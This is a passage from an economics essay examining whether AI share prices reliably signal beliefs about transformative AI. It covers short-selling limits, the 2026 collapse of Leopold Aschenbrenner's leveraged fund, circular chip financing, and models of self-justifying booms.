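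Robert Battalio and Paul Schultz, in *Options and the Bubble* (2006), doubted that restrictions on short selling mattered much. A pessimist who cannot borrow a share can make nearly the same bet with options, by buying the right to sell the share at a fixed price and selling the right to buy it at that price. If short sellers had been shut out, the share prices implied by options should have been well below actual prices. Battalio and Schultz examined trading within each day at the peak of the boom and found almost no gap. They concluded that ordinary investors could have bet against internet shares quite cheaply, so it seems that most pessimists were unwilling rather than unable to do so.

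In at least one case, short sellers clearly could not correct a price. In March 2000 the networking company 3Com sold about 5% of Palm, its handheld-computer business, to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at a little over 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed at $95 on its first day, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $145 or so, but it closed at $82. Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler calculated in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003) that these prices valued the rest of 3Com at minus $22 billion. One of the prices had to be wrong, whatever the future demand for handheld computers.

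The obvious trade was to buy 3Com and short Palm. But only a twentieth of Palm's shares were in circulation, and few of their owners were lending. The cost of borrowing peaked at about 35% a year. The negative value disappeared after about two months, as short sellers gradually found shares to borrow. By July they had sold short 147.6% of the float, which is possible because whoever buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. Lamont and Thaler found negative values in six of 18 such partial sales of technology subsidiaries. The mistake was therefore rare even at the height of the boom, but Palm shows how far a price can go wrong when the float is tiny and borrowing is difficult.

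### Why professionals may not step in

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) explains why a hedge fund might hold back from correcting a price, even though it can borrow shares and trade options. Suppose a fund shorts the $130 share, correctly believing it to be worth $100, and the price goes to $160 before it falls. Shorting the share is now a better bet than it was at $130, but the fund has lost $30 a share. Its clients can see the loss but not that the share is worth $100. Some of them withdraw their money, and the fund has to buy shares back at $160 to pay them, which pushes the price up further. Professional investors therefore do the least to correct a price when it is furthest from the share's true value, and a manager who expects such withdrawals will make a smaller bet from the start.

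Bets against transformative AI are very vulnerable to this problem because they have no natural end date. Traders betting against Palm knew roughly when 3Com would distribute its Palm shares. A fund that is right to expect no transformation by 2035 could have to hold its position through nine years of new models that excite investors, while its own clients grow impatient.

Julian Robertson's hedge fund firm, Tiger Management, largely avoided technology shares in the late 1990s. It performed badly, lost clients, and closed in March 2000, the month the technology market peaked. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel's *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004) found that most of its competitors had behaved differently. The paper used official filings in which 53 hedge fund managers listed their shareholdings. At the peak, the managers had about 31% of their share portfolios in technology,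 compared with 21% for the market. They also tended to reduce their holdings of particular shares before those shares fell, which suggests that these professionals knew the prices were too high and planned to sell to someone else in time, the resale motive in Harrison and Kreps's model.

The filings show what funds owned but not what they had shorted, so a fund with large technology holdings could have been betting against the sector overall. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked the funds' returns and found that they rose and fell with technology shares, which suggests the funds were not betting against the sector. Their result makes it risky to treat hedge fund buying as a sign that informed investors agree with a price. But it gives no reason to assume that today's funds secretly disbelieve in AI, since a fund that expects the boom to be justified would buy the same shares.

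### How far a flow of money moves the market

Many neutral investors, who have no view on AI, don't sell when optimists push a price up, because they follow fixed rules. An index fund holds each company's shares in proportion to the company's market value, so when Nvidia's share price doubles, the fund's Nvidia holding automatically doubles in value and the fund has no reason to sell.

Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated the effect of such rules in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021). They found that when investors move $1 from bonds into shares, the value of the whole stock market rises by about $5. To see how this can happen, suppose one fund owns all the shares in the market, worth $80, along with $20 of bonds, and its rules require it to keep 80% of its money in shares. An optimist swaps $1 of bonds for $1 of the fund's shares. The fund now has $21 of bonds,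 so its remaining shares must be worth $84 for the 80% rule to hold. Together with the optimist's $1 of shares, that makes the market worth $85, a rise of $5, even though only the optimist had a view on what the shares were worth.

Real funds have more freedom than this one, so the size of the effect has to be estimated from data. Gabaix and Koijen needed purchases that were not a response to economic news. They took the purchases of large groups of investors, removed the movements that the groups had in common, and measured how the market responded to what was left. The removal step is the weak point, because if some shared news remains in the data, large purchases and rising prices will occur together even if the purchases had no effect.

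Jules van Binsbergen, Benjamin David and Christian Opp raised a broader objection in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets* (2025). Investors respond to a price differently depending on where they expect it to go next. An investor who expects a rise to reverse within a month will sell, while one who expects it to last may do nothing. An estimate based on one kind of price movement can therefore be badly wrong for another. The multiplier of five suggests that flows can matter a lot, but it is unsuitable as a constant in a forecast.

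It also applies to money entering the stock market as a whole. For single companies, the effect is closer to $1 per dollar, because investors will readily swap one company's shares for another's but have no close substitute for shares in general. If AI optimists moved $100 billion from bonds into shares across the whole market, a multiplier of five would raise the value of American shares by $500 billion, or at most 1%. In the 400/80 example, a 1% rise in the price of 112 raises the implied probability by only about a third of a percentage point. If the same $100 billion went into one company worth $1 trillion, even a multiplier of one would raise its price by 10%, and the implied probability from 10% to 13.5%. Optimists who sell Nvidia to buy CoreWeave mainly change the price of one relative to the other.

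### Which AI shares doubters can bet against

The largest chipmakers appear to be cheap to short. Interactive Brokers' *IBKR's Hottest Shorts as of 06/19/2025* (2025) ranks the shares in which the broker's clients had the largest short positions, leaving out any that cost less than 1% a year to borrow. CoreWeave came first, and Nvidia was not in the top ten. Nvidia was worth far more than any company on the list, so even a small proportion of short sellers would probably have put it there. It was probably left out because its shares cost less than 1% a year to borrow. If so, Miller's argument does little to explain Nvidia's price, because doubters can bet against the company cheaply. Those who don't are held back by something else, such as fear of losses or uncertainty about their own view.

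CoreWeave's shares, by contrast, were scarce and expensive to borrow in the company's first months on the market. It listed in March 2025 at $40 a share and reached $187 on June 20. Interactive Brokers' *The Inner Core* reports that short sellers had borrowed nearly every share available for lending, and that borrowing fees went well above 100% a year. According to IHS Markit data, lending CoreWeave shares generated $266.3 million of revenue in June alone. In the first half of the year, it generated more revenue than lending any other company's shares.

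Fees of this size can make a bet unprofitable even when the short seller is right. CoreWeave's shares had fallen 31% from their June peak when the research firm S3 Partners estimated short sellers' gains at about $700 million. Borrowing costs were on course to take nearly a third of that, according to AllMind AI, an automated news service. The fees also give buyers a reason to pay more for a share than they think it is worth, because they can earn income by lending it out. Darrell Duffie, Nicolae Gârleanu and Lasse Pedersen showed in *Securities Lending, Shorting, and Pricing* (2002) that this income can lift a price above even the most optimistic investor's valuation.

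The fee for borrowing CoreWeave shares peaked around the end of the company's lock-up on August 14, 2025. EquiLend's *CRWV Lockup Sparks 44k+ bps Surge & CRCL May Be Next* puts the peak at 44,324 basis points, or about 443% a year, which costs a short seller 8.5% of the shares' value each week. The fee then collapsed. The share price had already fallen about two-fifths from its peak by early August, while the shares were still hard to borrow, so short-selling costs had not kept the price at its peak.

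Investors have since bet heavily against CoreWeave. Equibles, a financial data site, lists 64.6 million shares sold short at the end of March 2026, about 15% of the 419 million outstanding. Short sellers made about $806 million on paper when the price fell 15.5% in one day that October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave shorts collected $806 million in paper profit in a single day* (2026). That gain implies their positions were worth roughly $5.2 billion before the fall.

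SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, attracted short sellers even faster after listing in June 2026 at $135 a share. By mid-July, short sellers had sold about 185 million shares, worth $25 billion and equal to 29% of the float, according to The News International's *SpaceX stock under pressure as short sellers increase bets* (2026). The price had briefly dropped below $135. A week later, Reuters' *Short sellers notch US$15.5 billion profit as SpaceX shares slide* (2026) put their paper profit since the listing at $15.5 billion. So pessimists can sometimes short a newly listed stock, at least when the company is big enough for lenders to have plenty of shares to lend.

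Short sellers fared worse the following month. *Are SpaceX Shares at the Beginning of a Trillion-Dollar Short Squeeze?* (Terzo, 2026) reports that short interest fell from 34% to 11% while the price rose nearly 35% within weeks. Losses may have driven short sellers to buy back shares, as in Shleifer and Vishny's account. But short interest is usually measured as a fraction of the float, so it also falls when insiders become free to sell and the float grows. If the float had tripled, short interest would have dropped from 34% to 11% without any short seller closing a position.

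Anthropic will provide another test, because it sold only about 8.4% of its shares when it listed in November 2026. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) calculates from the prospectus that the number of shares free to trade could rise from 1.13 billion to about 2.75 billion within 76 days, with the next release on December 15. In Miller's example, raising the float from a fifth to two-fifths lowers the price from $130 to $110. Anthropic's price may fall by less, since the schedule is public and many insiders will keep their shares. Pessimists can also act before then. Investing.com's *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears* reports growing short positions, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *ANTY (ANTY) Stock Price, News & Analysis* reports that within a week of the listing traders were betting against the company through a leveraged fund tied to its shares.

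Pessimism seems to have been spreading across the AI sector. Equibles' *Short Interest Rose in 14 of 16 AI Stocks in Early November* found that the number of shares sold short increased even for some companies whose share prices were rising. In Diamond and Verrecchia's model, an unexpected increase in short selling is bad news. But some short sellers are only hedging. For example, they may own a company's convertible bonds (bonds that the holder can exchange for shares) and want protection if the shares fall. The number of shares sold short therefore overstates how many investors think the price is too high.

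Investors can't make any of these bets against an unlisted company. Someone who thinks a private AI company's price is absurdly high can only decline to buy, and the company needs just enough willing investors to fill its funding round. Nobody trades options on private shares. Shorting a listed shareholder or supplier is a poor substitute, because someone who shorted Amazon to bet against Anthropic before November 2026 would mostly have been betting against online shopping and cloud computing.

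## What borrowed money does to optimists' influence

Limits on short selling reduce doubters' influence on a price. Borrowing also shifts influence toward optimists, by letting them buy more shares than they could with their own money. Until the lender demands repayment, someone with $1 who borrows $2 adds as much to demand as someone with $3 who borrows nothing.

The economist John Geanakoplos built the best-known model of this effect. Geanakoplos (2010) calls the investors who value an asset most its "natural buyers". They may be more optimistic than the public, more tolerant of risk, or better informed about the asset. Geanakoplos was also a partner at the investment firm Ellington Capital, and a newspaper profile excerpted in *Booms, Busts, and the Leverage Cycle* (2009) says he noticed the pattern in his own part of the market before seeing it all over the world.

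### A model of borrowing and belief

In the simplest version, an asset will pay 1 if things go well and 0.2 if they go badly. Investors' probabilities of the good outcome run evenly from 0 to 1. Each investor starts with one unit of cash and one unit of the asset, cares only about expected wealth, and cannot sell short. An investor with probability h values the asset at

h × 1 + (1 − h) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8h

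Investors who value the asset above its price, p, spend all their cash on it, and the rest sell. Let h* be the marginal buyer's probability. The buyers are then a fraction 1 − h* of all investors. They have 1 − h* units of cash between them and buy h* units of the asset from everyone else, so

p × h* = 1 − h*

The price also equals the marginal buyer's valuation, 0.2 + 0.8h*. Solving the two equations gives a price of about 0.68 and an h* of about 0.60. The most optimistic 40% of investors own all of the asset. An analyst would infer a probability of 60% from the price, although the average investor's estimate is 50%.

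Now suppose buyers can borrow 0.2 against each unit of the asset. Lenders take no risk, because the asset always pays at least 0.2. The buyers end up with all of the asset, so they can borrow 0.2 in total:

p × h* = 1 − h* + 0.2

The price rises to about 0.75 and h* to about 0.69. Fewer than a third of investors now own all of the asset, and the implied probability has risen from 60% to 69% although no one's beliefs have changed. With no limit on borrowing, the most optimistic investor would buy all of it at a price of 1.

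If the optimists are better informed than other investors, borrowing improves the forecast. It also weakens the $1 trillion argument, since a well-informed minority can move a price without owning $1 trillion. But borrowing makes the price depend on how much lenders will lend, as well as on what investors believe.

### Why leveraged prices fall so far

A longer version of the model has two rounds of news. The asset pays 0.2 if both rounds are bad and 1 otherwise, and each investor applies the same probability h to each round. Lenders can work out that one round of bad news would reduce the price to 0.69, so at first they lend 0.69 against each unit. The opening price is 0.95, so a buyer needs only about 0.25 of their own money per unit, and the most optimistic 13% of investors can own all of the asset.

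If the first round is bad, the asset is worth exactly what these investors owe, and they lose all their money. The asset might now pay only 0.2, so lenders lend only that much per unit. The next buyers need 0.49 of their own money for each unit, even though the asset has become cheaper. These buyers are less optimistic, with probabilities between 62% and 87%.

The table gives the price at each stage and the probability it implies that the asset will pay 1.

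| | Price before bad news | Price after | Implied probability before | Implied probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the average belief set the price | 0.73 | 0.60 | 67% | 50% |
| No borrowing | 0.83 | 0.64 | 79% | 55% |
| Borrowing | 0.95 | 0.69 | 93% | 62% |

The bad news makes the average investor 17 percentage points less confident, but when investors can borrow, the probability implied by the price drops by more than 30 points. The price falls by 0.25, although no investor in the model lowers their own valuation by more than 0.20. The additional fall comes from a change in who sets the price. Without any borrowing, the price would still fall by 0.20. The crash also brings the price closer to the average belief, so in this model the forecast is further off during the boom than after the crash.

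Real lenders check their collateral every day, which can turn one fall in price into several. Suppose a fund has $1 of capital, borrows $2, and owns $3 of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund has $2.70 of shares and $0.70 of capital. To return to $3 of shares per $1 of capital, it must sell $0.60 of shares. If its lenders also get nervous and cut the limit to $2 per $1 of capital, it must sell $1.30, almost half of what it owns. Those sales push the price down again, and the lenders issue more margin calls. If the shares instead fell by 30% at once, the fund would have only $0.10 of capital left. A fund that had invested $1 without borrowing would still have $0.70 and could wait for the price to recover.

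Prices and debts can also fall together without any change in lending terms. Santos and Veronesi modelled an economy with no lending frictions, in which people become less willing to take risks in bad times. Leveraged households in the model still sell heavily as prices drop. So a leveraged investor's sale in a falling market doesn't by itself show that lenders caused the fall.

### The rise of Situational Awareness

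The hedge fund Situational Awareness is the clearest case of a leveraged AI optimist. Its founder, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, published a 165-page essay of the same name in June 2024. The essay called general AI "strikingly plausible" by 2027, with superintelligence soon after, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview the same day, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he described AI as an industrial process that would need giant computing clusters, power plants and chip factories.

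Aschenbrenner thought investors had missed this. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) quotes his estimate that if general AI were "priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x." So the fund deliberately bet that the market's forecast was too low. It bought shares in chip, data-center and power companies, and shorted companies it expected AI to hurt.

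Son (2026), in the CNBC story *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, reports that the fund's backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and that it started with $225 million. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. Prajan (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, gives its later returns as 56% in the last quarter of 2025 and 439% in 2026 before the crash. Those returns would have turned $1.5 billion into about $12.6 billion. Every published figure for the fund's size in July 2026 is well above $20 billion, so a large part of the money probably came from new clients. In the betting models, traders gain influence only through their winnings, but a successful fund manager also attracts other people's money and can borrow against that too.

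Many of Aschenbrenner's forecasts had come true by then. The New Yorker, quoted by Prajan, lists the huge growth in spending on AI infrastructure and the trouble at traditional software firms, among others. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, adds the rush to build gas-fired power for data centers. These successes are good evidence that he knew more than most investors about the build-out, but like success in forecasting chip demand, they are weaker evidence about transformative AI.

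### The July 2026 unwinding

Shares in the companies that supply the AI build-out fell sharply in July 2026. Memory-chip makers such as SK Hynix and Sandisk fell by about 30%, and the semiconductor sector had its worst month since 2002 (Roytburg 2026, *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*). The largest holdings of Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund at the end of March included Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave. All four had fallen more than 35% in the month to July 30 (Faber 2026, *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, CNBC). The software companies that the fund had shorted rose sharply at the same time, so it lost money on both its long and short positions.

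Roytburg, citing The Wall Street Journal, puts the fund's leverage at three to four times, meaning that it borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. These are different amounts, because a fund that borrows three dollars per dollar of capital owns four dollars of assets. Even three times leverage can't have applied to the whole fund throughout the month. With three dollars of shares per dollar of capital, a 30% fall would have cost the fund 90% of its capital before any loss on the shorts, but it reported losing 67%. The private stakes, about a third of its holdings, probably carried much less debt, and the fund also sold some shares as prices fell.

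The banks asked for more collateral, the fund sold shares to provide it, and the sales lowered prices further. Rival traders worked out which shares the fund owned and shorted them, expecting it to have to sell. Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run. By then, the fund's brokers, including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, were offering packages of its long and short positions to other firms.

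The fund also tried to sell private holdings, including $3.5 billion of its Anthropic stake, but that deal fell through. Before trading opened on July 30, the investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's public portfolio at more than 10% below market value. The Journal's report, *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026), specifies that Citadel took only the public positions that the fund had financed with debt. The trade publication Hedgeweek later described the transaction as a sale of the entire public portfolio.

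Sellers accept this kind of discount in order to sell quickly. In the 400/80 example, selling at a tenth below the price of 112 lowers the implied probability from 10% to 6.5%. The same share could produce both figures on the same morning without the buyer or the seller changing their view of AI. The Anthropic stake was never sold, so its price did not reflect this distress.

### How big the fund was

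Published figures for the fund's size are hard to reconcile. Faber called it a $24 billion fund on July 30. A day later, Son reported that it had peaked at $45 billion earlier that month and had around $10 billion left. Neither CNBC story explains the difference.

The $24 billion figure may be older than the $45 billion one. The fund was up 270% for the year by the end of May and 439% by the end of June, which implies a gain of about 46% in June. That would have turned $24 billion into $35 billion, and a strong start to July could have added the other $10 billion. Alternatively, $24 billion may have been the investors' capital and $45 billion the total including borrowed money, but the fund's leverage would then have been below two, well short of the reported three to four.

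If clients neither added nor withdrew much money, a fund that loses 67% and has $10 billion left must have started the month with about $30 billion. This fits the first explanation somewhat better and suggests that the fund lost about $20 billion over the calendar month. The $35 billion in The Free Press' *how to lose 35 billion* is the drop from the July peak.

The reported returns are at least consistent. A gain of 439% followed by a loss of 65% over the whole third quarter leaves an investor about 88.7% ahead, and Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* gives 88.5% for the year to September. Investors who joined at the start of the year still did very well, but those who joined at the end of June lost nearly two-thirds of their money betting on the same opinion about AI.

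The Kelly rule never risks ruin, so a fund that came this close to ruin was almost certainly betting more than the rule allows. The Free Press quotes a joke by Cliff Asness, who runs the hedge fund firm AQR, that "You never go full Kelly," which suggests the fund was following the rule.

### What the July fall showed about AI

Zuckerman and colleagues attribute the selloff to worries about massive capital spending and higher borrowing costs. Higher interest rates reduce the present value of distant profits even if investors' profit forecasts don't change, and a data center can lose money for its owner while the models it runs keep improving. But worries about spending can reflect doubts about AI, since investors who expected an industrial revolution within five years would presumably worry less about a few hundred billion dollars.

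The fund's own selling was probably too small to explain most of the fall. Suppose it had $30 billion of capital and owned $90 billion of shares, which is likely an overestimate, in companies worth $1 trillion together. As a rough rule, each dollar of selling lowers market value by $1, so selling all the shares on the open market would have caused a fall of 9%. In practice, Citadel took over much of the portfolio in one block. The effect could have been larger for smaller companies such as Nebius, and rivals' short selling added to it.

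Prices did rise once the fund was out of danger. Zuckerman and colleagues report gains in the portfolio's shares on the day news of the sale came out. *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, puts the rebound at 15% to 29% about a day after the sale. The article gets Aschenbrenner's university wrong, so its numbers may be unreliable too. If they are right, a share that had fallen 35% regained between about a quarter and half of its loss. Even this overstates the effect of forced selling, because the article also mentions that the US Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged, which would have helped these shares anyway.

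AI shares fell again in October 2026, after Situational Awareness had stopped borrowing. Nebius lost 35%, about as much as in July, and the data-center company IREN lost 41%, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. Other leveraged investors may have been selling, but these shares could fall by a third without the collapse of one famous fund. The margin calls probably made July's fall deeper and faster, and perhaps determined which shares fell most, but most of the decline looks like a change in what investors thought the build-out was worth.

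The fund was buying again soon after the crisis and had placed a $400 million bet by August 6, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*. 晓静 (2026) reports in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* that its disclosed holdings were worth $1.58 billion at the end of September. They included more than $440 million of the Australian computing provider SharonAI, which fell 58% in October, though nobody outside the fund knows whether it still owned the shares by then. It also held call options, which give the right to buy a share at a fixed price, on Nebius, Sandisk and the power supplier Bloom Energy. Options can multiply gains and losses much as debt does, but the buyer can lose only what the option cost and never faces a margin call.

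Aschenbrenner's forecasts did not become more cautious after his fund lost much of its influence on prices. A letter to investors dated November 24 predicts "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026).

### When believers push AI shares down

AI optimists may not favour every AI share. At the end of March 2026, Situational Awareness held put options, which gain value when a share falls, on about $8.5 billion of chip shares. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s Q1 2026 13F* lists puts on $2.04 billion of a fund that tracks the chip industry and $1.57 billion of Nvidia shares. These figures are the value of the underlying shares, and the options would have cost much less.

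The puts may have been a bet that chipmakers were overpriced compared with the companies that own data centers and power, insurance against a general fall in AI shares, or both. Either way, dealers who sell puts usually hedge by shorting the shares, so buying puts tends to push the price down. The fund's filings do not show short sales, so it is impossible to tell from them which motive mattered more. It is also unclear how much of the position was left by July, when the chip industry's worst month in 24 years should have made it very profitable.

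In the 400/80 example, pressure that lowers the price from 112 to 106 reduces the implied probability from 10% to about 8%. An analyst who relied on Nvidia's share price would then mistake one of the world's most confident believers in transformative AI for a doubter. Dina reports that Aschenbrenner also wrote in his November letter that he expects Nvidia to lose value. The fund has suspended short selling, so for now it can act on that view by not owning the shares.

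The software shorts can also distort a forecast that combines many prices. A fund that buys data-center shares and shorts software companies raises the prices of AI assets and lowers those of companies that AI could replace, which is the pattern such a forecast relies on. When the fund has to close its positions, it sells the data-center shares and buys back the software shares, so both price moves reverse. Data-center shares fell and software shares rose in July 2026, which is also what would happen if investors had decided that AI was less of a threat to software. An analyst who treated the two moves as independent evidence would have counted the same margin calls twice.

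## When optimists' spending becomes other companies' revenue

AI optimists can also raise share prices without buying listed shares. When they fund an AI lab, the lab spends much of the money on computing power, which brings in revenue for listed companies. Other investors value those companies partly on their revenue, so the optimists' funding can raise a chipmaker's share price in a way that looks like ordinary business success.

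Suppose an investor who expects transformative AI soon puts $1 into a lab. The lab spends 80 cents of it renting computing power from a cloud company. The cloud company spends 50 cents of that on chips, and the chipmaker pays 12 cents to the factories that make them. These suppliers report total sales of $1.42, although nobody outside the AI industry has bought anything yet. Sales totals normally count the same money more than once. When a shopper buys a loaf of bread, for example, part of the price is counted in the sales of the farmer, the miller and the baker. But the shopper wants the bread now, whereas the investor is paying for computing power that other people may want later.

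Each dollar of profit on these sales can then add many dollars to the chipmaker's market value. Nvidia reported net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, a margin of 56%. At that margin, 50 cents of chip sales produces 28 cents of profit. If investors value the chipmaker at 25 times its annual profit and expect the sale to recur every year, its market value rises by $7, compared with 28 cents if they knew the sale would happen only once.

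In circular financing, the chipmaker itself supplies the dollar. It ends up with 72 cents less cash and a stake in the lab. It books the dollar as an investment rather than a cost, so it still reports 28 cents of profit.

Accounting rules also make profits look higher early in a boom. *Red Teaming The AI Investment Thesis*, from the newsletter rockandturner, gives the example of a cloud company that buys $30 billion of chips. The seller reports the revenue immediately, but the buyer records the chips as an asset and spreads their cost over the years it uses them. Over four years, that is an expense of $7.5 billion a year, starting only when the chips go into service.

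Debt can make chip sales larger than the funding behind them. If a lab promises to pay a cloud company 80 cents a year for five years, a lender may accept the contract as collateral and lend the cloud company $2 to buy chips immediately.

In the 400/80 example, suppose optimists' spending raises a chipmaker's share price from 112 to 120. An analyst who still values the share at 80 without transformative AI will infer a probability of 12.5% instead of 10%. Another analyst, who notices the higher sales and raises the 80 to 88, will infer about 10.3%. The second forecast barely changes, but it now uses too high a value for the ordinary business, because some of those sales would disappear if optimists stopped funding labs.

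### How large the loop is

Nvidia is at the center of most of these deals. In *Is there an AI bubble?*, a map of circular AI deals, Francis (2026) puts Nvidia's stakes in its customers at $99 billion in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. Nvidia's spending on AI companies' stock grew nearly twelvefold in a year, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

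Some of the increase in the stakes came from rising valuations. Nvidia's balance sheet shows about $35 billion of listed shares and unlisted securities in January 2026, so the total grew by roughly $64 billion in the next six months, more than the company spent on stakes in nine months. American accounting rules generally count such gains as profit. A funding round that values a lab more highly can therefore raise Nvidia's reported profit even if Nvidia sells nothing.

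Nvidia's revenue in the last two quarters of those nine months was $212 billion. Even if customers had spent all $58.1 billion on Nvidia's chips, that would have supplied at most about 27% of this revenue, and a smaller share of revenue over the full nine months. Most of Nvidia's sales therefore need another explanation, though customers may have borrowed against the money Nvidia gave them to buy more chips.

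Nvidia also helps customers borrow by guaranteeing their obligations. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that these guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion. Up to $105 billion of that covers data centers for OpenAI and takes effect in stages as builders complete them. A guarantee can make lenders willing to finance a building they would otherwise find too risky, and Nvidia pays only if its partner cannot.

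The OpenAI guarantee shows why headline figures need checking. Francis notes that press reports in July 2026 described $600 billion of financing between Nvidia and OpenAI. The contract they signed in August was for a guarantee of up to $105 billion. Adding up announcements would have overstated this deal by almost $500 billion, and many other reported figures come from non-binding letters of intent.

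Anthropic's commitments are firmer. Its amended prospectus lists $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing power, according to Francis. About half of that falls due before the end of 2030, an average of roughly $110 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the latest quarter, or $68 billion a year at that rate. The $119.5 billion from its November listing and private share sale would cover about a year of the payments at most. The contracts are binding, but Anthropic can honour them only if its revenue grows quickly or investors keep supplying money.

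The big technology companies spend more than any lab. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total was $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and as of June, forecasts for 2026 came to $755 billion. The 2026 forecast equals about 2.4% of American GDP, compared with a peak of around 1.5% for telecommunications investment in the late 1990s. The 2.4% is approximate because some of the spending goes on warehouses and ordinary offices, and some is abroad.

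### Money from outside the loop

Vendor finance, in which a supplier lends to or invests in its customers, is common and often harmless. Carmakers, for example, lend to buyers who want cars and can repay the loans from their wages. Problems arise when customers have no other source of money, as was true of some telecom equipment makers' customers in the 1990s.

In September 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang defended the company's investments by saying that it puts "a little bit of money in, and a lot of money comes back" (quoted in Francis). Comparing Nvidia's investments with its revenue supports this. But the money that comes back may still come from other AI optimists, so the defence shows only that Nvidia itself is not paying for most of the boom.

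A better defence is that the largest buyers of chips are rich. *Is AI a Circular Money Machine?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points to their real earnings and strong cash flows. Amazon can pay for data centers from its profits on shopping and cloud services, whatever happens to AI labs. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) puts Nvidia's quarterly sales to the largest cloud companies at $60.1 billion, and its sales to other data-center customers, which include specialist AI clouds and industrial firms, at $47.5 billion. Sales to the second group had grown by 195% in a year, which implies growth of about 71% for the first. So sales have grown faster to the group that includes the most heavily indebted customers, though that group also includes manufacturers with no part in the loop.

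Nvidia also said in its August 2026 results that demand had broadened from the previous year, when one lab was driving the build-out, to several leading labs and many start-ups. This makes Nvidia less dependent on any single customer. But if all the labs raise money from investors who share the same optimism, an end to that optimism would hurt them all at once.

What users pay is the clearest evidence of outside demand. Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in a quarter comes from customers who could stop paying if its models were useless to them, even if some are start-ups spending investors' money. That revenue is still small compared with spending on the build-out. Francis cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that this spending needs an AI market of $6 trillion a year by 2031, while today's uses could produce between $1.2 trillion and $1.8 trillion. If new uses don't supply the difference,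 the industry is overbuilding.

Lenders have become more sceptical of some companies in the loop. Minevich (2026), in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, reports that the yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds went above 16% in October, and that Reuters put the company's chance of default within five years at nearly 63%. This happened even though Nvidia had promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032. But these figures are a poor guide to belief in transformative AI. A bondholder gets the same repayment whether AI is a decent business or a new industrial revolution, so the bond's price mostly reflects the chance that the business does badly.

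Circular deals also make a chipmaker's shares more sensitive to news. If a lab fails, its supplier loses both future sales and the value of its stake in the lab, and may have to pay on a guarantee. The International Monetary Fund calls this "wrong-way risk". Swings in the implied probability are therefore larger than they would be if the same customers had bought the same chips with their own money.

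### How a boom could help justify itself

High share prices may help create the economy that investors expect. Caballero (2026) models how this could happen in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*. He points out that share prices, which are usually judged against fundamental value, also affect how much companies build, and so change the economy that later determines that value.

In the model, the stock of capital grows at the rate

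ψ ln(q) − δ

where q is the market value of capital divided by the cost of building it, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to prices. If investors will pay $1.50 for a data center that costs $1 to build, companies build more of them. A high price is another name for cheap funding.

AI capital does tasks that workers used to do, so as it accumulates, a larger share of income goes to the people who own it. These owners save more as they get richer, which lowers the interest rate. Once the economy has settled, the rate is

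ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth, ρ is their impatience to consume, and θ is how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 4%, for instance, an increase in θW from 0.25 to 1 lowers the interest rate from 3.2% to 2%. At the lower rate, owners are content with a smaller return, so they are willing to hold a much larger stock of capital. The economy can therefore settle either with little AI capital and a higher interest rate, or with a lot of AI capital and a lower one. A threshold separates the two.

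Investors with accurate expectations never take the economy from the first state to the second, because the high-capital path isn't available until enough capital exists. Temporary overoptimism can get it there. Investors start out believing that AI capital will earn an extra return of x₀ a year, so they pay more for it and companies build. The extra return never appears, and after t years the belief has faded to

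x₀ / (1 + h₀t)

where h₀ measures how fast investors learn at the start. Suppose they begin by expecting an extra 4%, and the boom needs them to expect at least 2% for its first two years. With h₀ at 0.25, they still expect about 2.7% after two years, and the boom survives this stage. With h₀ at 1, the belief falls to 2% after one year, and the boom collapses. The capital already built doesn't vanish, but its price drops and owners stop replacing it, so the economy drifts back to where it began. If capital passes the threshold first, prices still fall, but the economy keeps growing towards the high-capital state without help from the mistaken belief.

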